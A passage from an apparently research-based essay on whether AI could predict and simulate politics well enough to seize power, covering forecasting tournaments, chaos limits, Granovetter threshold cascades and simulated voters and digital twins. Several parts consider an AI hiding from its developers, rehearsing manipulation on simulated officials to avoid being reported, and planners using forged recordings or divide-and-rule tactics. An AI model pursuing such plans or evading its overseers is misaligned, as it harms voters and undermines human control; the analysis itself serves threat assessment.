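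If the answer is indeed "fewer than two", the humans did better on this question, but one result is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. The political scientists gave this outcome an 86% chance and FutureSearch gave it 63%, so it would favour the political scientists' estimate by a factor of only about 1.4. The forecasts also date from different times. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports that Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, eight weeks before the date of the Metaculus figures.

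The political scientists were less successful with a related prediction. Before the election, they widely expected prominent Republicans to deny that the results were legitimate. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who co-directs Bright Line Watch, says this didn't happen, perhaps because the defeat was too clear to deny. President Trump said he would accept the results, but the Los Angeles Times reports that he had gone back on this by 20 November, so whether the prediction failed may depend on when it is judged.

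The AI systems were more impressive at finding facts that people had overlooked. One Metaculus question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign. The community put the chance at 7%, while Preseen and FutureSearch put it at 100% and 99%. Both systems had found that a former vice admiral became a candidate for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which met the question's detailed criteria. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question, which the community had put at 13%.

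But they sometimes saw a decisive fact where there wasn't one. Preseen gave a 98% probability that some state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, but the evidence didn't persuade Bright Line Watch. Such errors badly hurt a forecaster's score in a tournament. They matter less to someone looking for a scandal to exploit, who can check each lead before using it.

For 2027 and 2028, where all the events forecast were still in the future, the AI systems and the Metaculus community largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.88, though that doesn't show that either is right. The AI systems also disagreed among themselves about which period to use for base rates. For example, how often the Justice Department pursues the president's opponents looks very different if one counts from the 1970s than if one counts only 2025 and 2026. A longer record gives more cases, but political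 conditions may have changed too much for the older ones to be a good guide. Forecasters have a similar problem with AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best humans and machines have underestimated AI progress every year, which matters for predicting how governments will respond to it.

### What would happen if

Nearly all these tests measure ordinary forecasts, but a planner choosing an action also needs conditional and causal ones.

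About a year before its parity announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, which reports conversations with the institute's experts, the systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts expect gradual improvement. In 2026 they still thought AI was worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person. They were working on a better test.

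Bright Line Watch found the same weakness. It asked political scientists, Preseen and FutureSearch to assume that an attack on democratic rules had happened and forecast whether it would succeed. In at least one explanation, FutureSearch didn't treat the attack as having happened. Some of the political scientists may have made the same mistake, but they didn't have to explain their answers.

The survey also shows why conditional forecasts are useful. The political scientists thought it unlikely that candidates would refuse to concede, and gave only a 27% chance that a refusal would keep the winner out of office. They thought an investigation of a prominent Democrat fairly likely, and if one happened, they put a 79% chance on charges and 7% on a conviction by 2030. Someone who wanted to overturn an election could conclude that refusing to concede would probably fail, while someone who wanted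 to keep an opponent busy with lawyers could conclude that an investigation would probably work.

Causal forecasts are harder still, as in the earlier example of a party leader whose resignation might bring down a coalition. An AI could try to isolate the resignation's effect by making many conditional forecasts. It could compare cases in which the party had already decided to leave the coalition with cases in which it hadn't, and do the same for the state of the economy and the date of the next election. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The method fails if the list omits the most important factor, such as a secret deal with the opposition.

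The institute is using Freeciv to measure causal forecasting directly. Freeciv is a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which players build and govern rival empires. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as whether an alliance breaks up, and play on from that point many times. They can then compare the true effect of the change with the AI's prediction.

Freeciv is much simpler than politics, so a good score there would not show that AI can forecast the effect of a real resignation. But researchers could use the game to measure how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones. If the loss is large even in a game where they can record every move, it will probably be at least as large in a parliament, where the most important conversations are private.

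## Are there limits to prediction that no intelligence could overcome?

An AI that could read every private message in a parliament would have a large advantage over today's forecasters. It still might not be able to predict who will govern in ten years, because some events may depend on details too small for anyone to measure. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no real superintelligence could do this, even with unlimited computing power, because it could never measure the present exactly.

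### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Their argument relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Jeffrey Heninger's example, written for the research group AI Impacts, is a pinball bouncing between three round posts on a flat, frictionless table. Each post has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between posts is 5 cm.

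Suppose the ball hits a post a small distance db to one side of where you aimed. Because the post is curved, the ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle, and it leaves in a direction that is wrong by twice that difference. By the time it reaches the next post, the sideways error has grown to at least (2L/R)db, which is 5db. Every further bounce multiplies the error by at least five again.

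An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a post, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a post may miss it. A better launcher won't help much, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle matters at this scale. Fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and that error grows too.

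The same reasoning gives a general formula for the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a base rate:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is the horizon, δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error you can tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, so after a time t, an error of δ has become δe^(λt). If we measure time in bounces, λ for the pinball is ln 5, or about 1.61. With Δ at 2 cm and δ at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, T is about 11.9 bounces.

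Better measurement adds few bounces because δ is inside the logarithm. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/1.61, or about four. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A superintelligence with equipment a million times more precise could predict almost 12. That is nearly four times as many as the player, a large advantage, but no amount of further thought would let it predict 20.

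Weather forecasters face a similar limit. Heninger and Johnson estimate that after about ten days, a simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on the local climate. They note that short-range forecasts seem to have improved at a constant rate, and suspect that this took exponentially more computing power.

Some features of a chaotic system, such as its averages, can still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Political base rates, such as the share of countries that have a coup each year, may also be predictable even when nobody can predict the date of a particular coup. In more complicated chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

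### Is politics like pinball?

The calculation does count against plans that rely on a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story that Heninger and Johnson have heard but not found in writing. An AI locked in a box says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, until factories produce the means to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call such arguments ridiculous because the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

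Beyond such extreme cases, applying the pinball result to societies is an analogy, not a proof. To use the formula for a government, you would need a value for λ. You would have to define a small error in the government's state and measure how it grows, but nobody has equations for a government or a second copy of one to compare. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), describe large human systems as "chaotic", but add in a footnote that they don't mean the full formal definition. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) is also cautious, and notes that its authors have little expertise on societies. Its clearest example is road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. It is more sceptical about financial markets, where traders who find a pattern will exploit it until it disappears.

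Societies also have arrangements that make errors shrink. If a minister falls ill, a deputy signs the papers, and if a snowstorm keeps members away from a vote, the speaker can postpone it. Other accidents may matter a great deal. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but no one can say how. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a century, but it has little bearing on short-term forecasts, such as whether next spring's budget will pass.

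The evidence for chaos is better for individual neurons than for governments. Experiments have found chaotic behaviour in single neurons and small networks, with errors growing noticeably in less than a second. Findings for the whole brain are mixed. If chaos reaches that level, even a perfect copy of a president's brain would soon choose different words from the original, though both might still veto the same bill.

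### Are the best strategists the cleverest people?

Barak and Edelman argue, without assuming chaos in the strict sense, that better analysis greatly improves short-term forecasts. As the horizon lengthens, everyone's errors grow, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer a great deal, but the head of a company or a country much less.

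Barak and Edelman also think that an AI with long-term aims would face humans who use other AI systems for short-term work such as writing software, securing computers and analysing data. In their view, arguments about AI takeover are wrong to assume that the humans would be unaided. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have a decisive advantage.

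Their evidence comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they were called up for the army, as reported by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
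| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Someone who scores 0.7 standard deviations above average does better than about three-quarters of the population. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Scores on the test run from 1 to 9, and a 9 is only two standard deviations above average, so no group could have reached three. Leaders averaged far less than 9, however, so this limit doesn't remove the gap between them and doctors. Chief executives of large firms also scored higher than those of small ones. Barak and Edelman's criterion implies they should score lower, because the head of a large firm has to anticipate more people.

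The table also shows who gets a job, not how much better a more intelligent person would do it. AI Impacts points out that if voters and company boards value other qualities, such as charisma, leaders could have modest scores even though intelligence helps them do the job. An AI might avoid that trade-off between intelligence and other qualities by supplying the analysis to a charismatic politician.

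Heninger and Johnson mainly reply that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller advantage, but haven't shown that it is close to zero. Even a small advantage can add up over many decisions. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 55% of the time. Over 101 independent decisions, she has about an 84% chance of being right more often than wrong. But she is barely better than a coin toss on any one decision, and an attempt to take power may depend on two or three decisions that nobody can repeat.

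### One person in a crowd

A crowd can be unpredictable even if errors don't grow with time. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third. This threshold cascade continues until all 100 are rioting.

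If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with a single rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, so a forecaster using an opinion poll that measured only the average could not tell which crowd was about to riot.

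Granovetter designed this crowd to be fragile, but he found a similar jump in a less artificial one, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, the riot stops at about six people. If it is slightly larger, almost everyone joins, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest. The outcome is easy to predict away from this tipping point. Practically nobody riots with a standard deviation of 5, and nearly everyone does with 20. A forecaster might therefore be right about most crowds but unable to predict a few, without always knowing which ones.

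Real thresholds are also hard to observe. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People under a repressive government often hide their opinions, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Someone who hates the regime may applaud it because her neighbours do, and they may be applauding for the same reason. The opposition then looks small even to its own members, until a few people speak out and others discover that they aren't alone.

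Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People tend to exaggerate afterwards how much they foresaw, so the true share who were surprised may have been higher.

An AI with access to private messages could learn much of what people hide, so this limit is partly a lack of information. But the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, and they couldn't have predicted that the Wall would open on the evening of 9 November. It opened after a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference that new travel rules applied immediately. A person's threshold is also harder to discover than her opinions, because it depends on what she would do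 in a situation she has never been in, and she may not know that herself.

### Thousands of facts about each child

If hidden information is the problem, collecting much more data might help. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this on individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the study had nearly 13,000 variables from interviews, tests and home visits until the child was nine.

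The organisers asked research teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main carer had lost a job, or the main carer had taken job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families, built their models, and predicted the outcomes for the rest. 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used modern machine learning.

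The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for someone who predicts the average for every family and 1 for someone who is always right. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

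Salganik and colleagues then compared the entries with a simple model that used four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status, and a measure related to the outcome, taken when the child was nine. The best machine-learning entries were only slightly more accurate. The teams also usually mispredicted the same families, so a cleverer way of analysing these data would probably not have helped much.

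This is consistent with a limit on prediction, but the limit may come from the data. Each team had only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, which makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. The surveys may also have missed important facts, and a lot can happen to a family between a child's ninth and fifteenth birthdays.

In politics, a group's behavior can be easier to predict than an individual's. A housing office may be unable to predict which families will face eviction, yet estimate quite accurately how many will. A party that targets an electorate likewise needs to predict only the totals. A plan that depends on what one judge or one wavering minister will do requires the harder prediction about an individual.

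### Acting without seeing far ahead

Taken at face value, the argument for a low ceiling on prediction would also rule out successful human planning. Yet people start companies and win wars even though they can't predict the weather a month ahead. To show that an AI could not do much better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and the pinball and crowd examples don't show that.

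Scientists have learned to predict things that once seemed unpredictable. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology developed. A scientist in 1850 who declared the weather unpredictable would have been wrong about forecasts a day ahead, though right about forecasts a month ahead. An AI might similarly find early signs of a coalition's collapse that no one has thought to look for. But we can't infer from the history of meteorology whether such signs exist, because the atmosphere obeyed known physical laws and coalitions may not follow any comparable laws.

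People can also avoid relying on what they can't predict. According to AI Impacts, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They rarely send it among the posts, where its path is hard to predict. A governing party that can't predict the next election can redraw district boundaries so that it wins under almost any plausible vote. The plotters in Forethought's coup report replace soldiers with machines, so they don't have to predict whether soldiers will obey.

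A chaotic system can still be controlled. AI Impacts says the controller must be able to correct the system before its errors grow too large, using the same kind of influence as the disturbances. Suppose a player could measure the pinball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to roughly half a millimetre before the next correction, so the player could keep the ball bouncing between the posts indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

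A chief whip, who keeps a party's members of parliament in line, works in much this way. She talks to members every week and offers a concession or a warning when one begins to waver, so she doesn't need to know what each will think in a year. The organiser of a demonstration that has stalled at one person doesn't need to know everyone's threshold either, if he can see that it has stalled and persuade a friend to join.

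Sotala's reply relies on this kind of adaptation. He agrees that no AI could write a plan for world conquest that covers every contingency, but notes that chess players can't calculate a win from the first move either. They win by responding better than their opponents as the game develops. He cites Kahneman and Klein's distinction between long-term political forecasts, which they think have practically no validity, and war or poker, where the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. Surprises may also help a well-prepared actor. Tetlock found no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he thinks they could have forecast what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

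Sotala concludes from this that the limits of prediction do little to limit what AI can do. That conclusion is too strong for politics, because continual correction requires up-to-date information and the means to act on it. A president has both, but an AI hiding from its developers may have neither, and every extra intervention gives someone another chance to notice it. Relying on correction instead of foresight therefore favours actors who already have power. Even for them, a riot can spread within an hour, before anyone has arranged a correction, and rivals will be making corrections of their own.

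### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

We can't tell from these arguments how far today's best forecasters are from the limit, and in 2026 this became a public dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they attribute this to "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance and people are already close to the limit.

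Daniel Reeves, who expects AI to become far better than people at most things, agrees with them about forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasts of next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly superhuman at best. (A footnote exempts "an actual superintelligence", because he is writing about the next couple of years.)

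Reeves draws on an earlier study of betting markets. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared these markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, the model starts with a 58% chance for the home team, which is the share of games that home teams win, and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance. For films, the model uses only the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release.

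| Typical error in predicting | The average every time | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final points difference in football | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Opening-weekend film revenue (natural logarithm) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets beat the simple models by only 3% and 6%. Goel and colleagues thought differences of this size would rarely matter in politics or business, where important decisions are infrequent and forecasts are one of many sources of error.

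Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that 3% is larger than it sounds. In football, moving from the simple model to the market reduces the error half as much as learning how good the two teams are. Sports leagues also use salary caps and other rules to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves little to predict. This objection is reasonable, but Goel and colleagues partly anticipated it by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, where the markets still beat the simple model only slightly.

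The film results are harder for Alexander to explain, because studios don't try to make revenue unpredictable. The market's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.9, and the simple model's by a factor of 2.0 (both converted from logarithms). But the market's predictions reflect only what its traders worked out, and they may all have missed something. The study is good evidence that people's extra effort improved predictions only slightly, but much weaker evidence about how well a different kind of forecaster could do.

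Alexander also argues that geopolitics leaves more room for skill than sport does. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat someone who always answers 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets do so by about 0.04. Some of this difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the professionals' score must be about 0.12, but we can't tell from this number where the limit is. If every event truly had either an 86% or a 14% chance of happening, and the professionals knew which, they would score 0.12 on average, and no intelligence could do better. If facts nobody had noticed already settled every event, the professionals could still score 0.12, but a better forecaster could get close to zero.

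Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans. To suggest how much better, he uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it beat Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety says it beat earlier superforecasters, it would score 65. He admits that such comparisons can't convincingly establish the limit. They also assume that AI will surpass the best humans, and use past gains only to estimate by how much.

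Alexander also disagrees with Barak and Edelman about distant events. He suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, because this depends more on broad forces than on luck. That could be true of some slow trends, but such a forecast offers little help to someone who needs to know which party will be in power when AI takes those jobs.

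More data should narrow the dispute soon. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) already reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, but these fit both views, because both sides expected AI to reach roughly the human level. Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI scores rise far above those of professional teams answering the same questions at the same time, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong. A plateau would be harder to interpret. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made similar errors because they used the same data, and AI systems that read the same news could stop improving at the same point while a forecaster with better sources continued to improve.

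## Can AI simulate voters and leaders well enough to test a plan on them?

A planner with a faithful simulation of an electorate could run the same election twice, once with the simulated voters hearing a forged recording of the finance minister and once without it. The difference in votes would be the effect of the recording, which is the causal forecast that the third of the five steps requires.

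Rehearsal also reduces the risk of exposure. An AI hiding from its developers can't safely try twenty approaches on real officials, since one of them would probably report it, but it could try thousands on simulated ones. How useful this is depends on how closely the simulations match real behavior. Researchers have tested this fairly thoroughly for simulated publics, but much less for simulated leaders and parliaments.

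### Building a simulated respondent

The simplest way to simulate a voter is to give a language model a short description, such as "a married Catholic woman of 45 in Ohio who leans Republican", and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions whose demographics match the census produces a simulated poll.

Political campaigns were already buying polls of simulated voters in 2024. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) described a start-up called Aaru, which gave each simulated voter hundreds of traits and let it read news online to mimic a real voter's media diet. A poll of about 5,000 simulated voters took at most 90 seconds and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people. Aaru's poll of a Democratic primary in New York came within 371 votes of the result, but one accurate poll is weak evidence that the method works.

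In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated people from long interviews instead of short descriptions. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. Gallup now builds its simulated respondents in much the same way, from interviews and survey answers.

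The 2024 version of this work became known for a figure of 85%, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, explain as a ratio. People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park's team divided the simulations' accuracy by the rate at which people agreed with their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, on questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes:

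| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews now score 87% on the ratio measure, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. It is fairer to say that interviews and surveys together close about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. That is still a real achievement. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Someone with a politician's private letters might therefore not need an interview, though the researchers didn't test this.

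### Right on average, wrong about everyone

A simulation can be accurate in one way and useless in another. Suppose five members of a governing party would rate a budget deal from 0 to 10, and a planner has three simulations of them:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara | David | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Correct average only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct average and spread | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
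| Individuals roughly correct | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A planner who wants to know how the party as a whole feels needs only the average. To find out whether the party might split, she also needs the spread, which a row of fives doesn't show. To recruit a rebel, she needs to know what each member thinks. If she relied on the simulation with the correct average and spread, she would approach Eva, who is the deal's keenest supporter and would probably tell the prime minister.

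### The 2026 elections as a test

Averages should be the easiest of these to match, but most tests have used elections whose results could have been in the models' training data. The American midterms of November 2026 allowed a fairer test.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters biographies and memories of important events, and showed some of them the news. It estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points for the House of Representatives. According to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), ordinary polls had put the lead at nearly 9 points, and the counted lead was about 12 points two days after the election and expected to reach 13. Compared with that expected lead, the simulated voters were about 6 points too Democratic and the polls about 4 points too Republican.

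Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 Senate races. The company created 1,000 simulated voters per state, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. The forecasts' typical error in the margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. The forecasts were right about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages were right in 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this result favors its business, but it made the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

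Verasight's simulated voters were 5.7 points too Republican on average, and Jonaitis's were about as far off in the Democratic direction. The two projects forecast different races, but their opposite errors suggest that the direction of the bias depends on how the voters are built. If so, a planner can't simply subtract the bias, as she could if it always leaned the same way.

Verasight's simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between groups, such as old and young, but understated their size. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A campaign already knows how committed partisans will vote, so it would mainly want to simulate these less predictable voters.

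A European model had similar results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the model correctly predicted the direction of group differences in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 50% for guessing. It had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of those differences. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match the model's prediction, compared with 5.6% to match a prediction that every group answered like the whole country. The model runs on a laptop, though, so no AI company could notice what plans a user was testing on it.

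### Where the disagreement goes

Simulated respondents usually agree with each other more than real people do. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers to moral questions with the answers people in Singapore gave in the World Values Survey. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was less than a quarter of that of the real ones. Every simulated respondent gave the same answer about violence against other people. On homosexuality, about which Singaporeans openly disagree, the simulated standard deviation was as much as 70% of the real one.

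The loss depends heavily on the method. Park and colleagues retained 70% of the spread with demographic descriptions and 87% with interviews and surveys. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested models in Mandarin and found that they kept about 85% of the variance, more than a conventional statistical model did.

Part of the cause is how researchers ask the question. If 70% of people would choose A and 30% would choose B, A is the best single guess about almost anyone, so a model asked a thousand times for one person's answer may give A nearly every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that asking the same model for the percentages directly often gave much better results, and cut the gap between its answers and people's by more than half.

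But percentages don't show which opinions go together. A planner trying to break up a coalition may want to find voters who favour both higher taxes and stricter border control. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared simulated people's full sets of answers with the range found among real people. In its main tests, every language model did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately at random. Simulations can also miss small minorities. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found options that no simulated respondent ticked on questions that allow several answers.

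When a simulation understates disagreement, the error matters most in a threshold cascade, because people with unusually low thresholds start it. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, if the average threshold is 25 and the real standard deviation is 15, nearly everyone ends up rioting. A simulation that matched the average but kept only 70% of the spread would have a standard deviation of 10.5. It would show the riot stopping at about one person, and a government that relied on it would wrongly conclude that there was no danger of a large riot.

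Simulated respondents in these surveys also answer alone, so the surveys miss how people influence each other, even if each answer is accurate. In Kuran's account, East Germans changed their behaviour when they saw their neighbours change theirs.

### Twins of particular people

Companies often call a simulation of one real person a *digital twin*. Peng and colleagues ran the largest public test of digital twins. They started with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves, including their personality, abilities and finances, and gave each person's answers to a language model to create a twin. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, and their twins answered the same questions.

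The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve and a planner uses the twins to guess which of two people is more sympathetic to a proposal. At that correlation, she will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Correlations were even lower for political questions. In estimating the average answer to a question, the twins were about as accurate as a survey of ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did little better, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

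Park and colleagues did far better, with a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions that have graded answers. By the same calculation, the planner would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 77% if she used people's own answers from two weeks earlier. Their newer model may explain some of the difference, but so may the questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that repeated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. Peng's team asked about matters further from what the twins had seen, such as whether people would accept an algorithm that decides whom to hire. A planner who wants to know how a minister will react to a scandal that hasn't happened yet faces a task more like Peng's than Park's.

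Predicting behaviour was harder than predicting opinions. Park and colleagues also had people play games for real money, in which they could share a sum with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. Even the most detailed simulations predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone behaved like the average participant. The simulated players were too rational, and came closer than real people to the choice that earned the most money. Peng's team found the same tendency, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares digital twins to *Homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested person assumed in economics textbooks.

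This is a serious flaw for anyone testing a divide-and-rule plan. The managers in Gdańsk offered their shipyard workers a pay rise to abandon the other strikers. They wrongly expected the workers to accept it and go home, and simulated workers might well have done so.

### Choosing between messages

A planner may often need to know only which of several messages works best. Simulation has a much better record at this than at predicting what people will do.

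For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read one text, others read another, and everyone then answers the same question. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers after reading each text, and used the difference between the two average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. In the published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, the correlation remained high for experiments that weren't online before GPT-4's training ended, so the accuracy didn't come just from memorized results.

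The same version includes a second test on 15 "megastudies", each of which compares many interventions. The correlation was lower than in the first test, but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts. The second test is probably closer to a campaign's real problem, since a campaign has to choose among rival messages with the same purpose.

Even a mediocre ranking is useful when many messages can be tested easily. Suppose a campaign writes 100 messages whose real effects average 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If simulated and real effects follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.85, the message that ranks first in the simulation will gain about 4.1 points on average, compared with 2 for a message picked at random. With a correlation of 0.4, it will still gain about 3.

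Simulations are much less reliable at predicting the size of an effect. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. If a simulation exaggerated the effect of a campaign's message by 4.9 times, a simulated gain of 10 points would mean a real gain of about 2. In one experiment, real people hardly reacted, yet the demographic simulation produced a clear positive effect and the survey-based one a clear negative effect. A planner can use such tools to choose between messages, but has less reason to trust them on whether a message will be enough to win.

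Better training may reduce these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies that weren't in the training data. But the experiments mostly record answers people give shortly after reading something, whereas in a campaign, opponents have time to reply before people vote.

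### Negotiating with people: Cicero

Leaders are harder to simulate than publics, because a planner can't average out errors when predicting one person. Much of the research uses games instead of real leaders. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no promise is binding.

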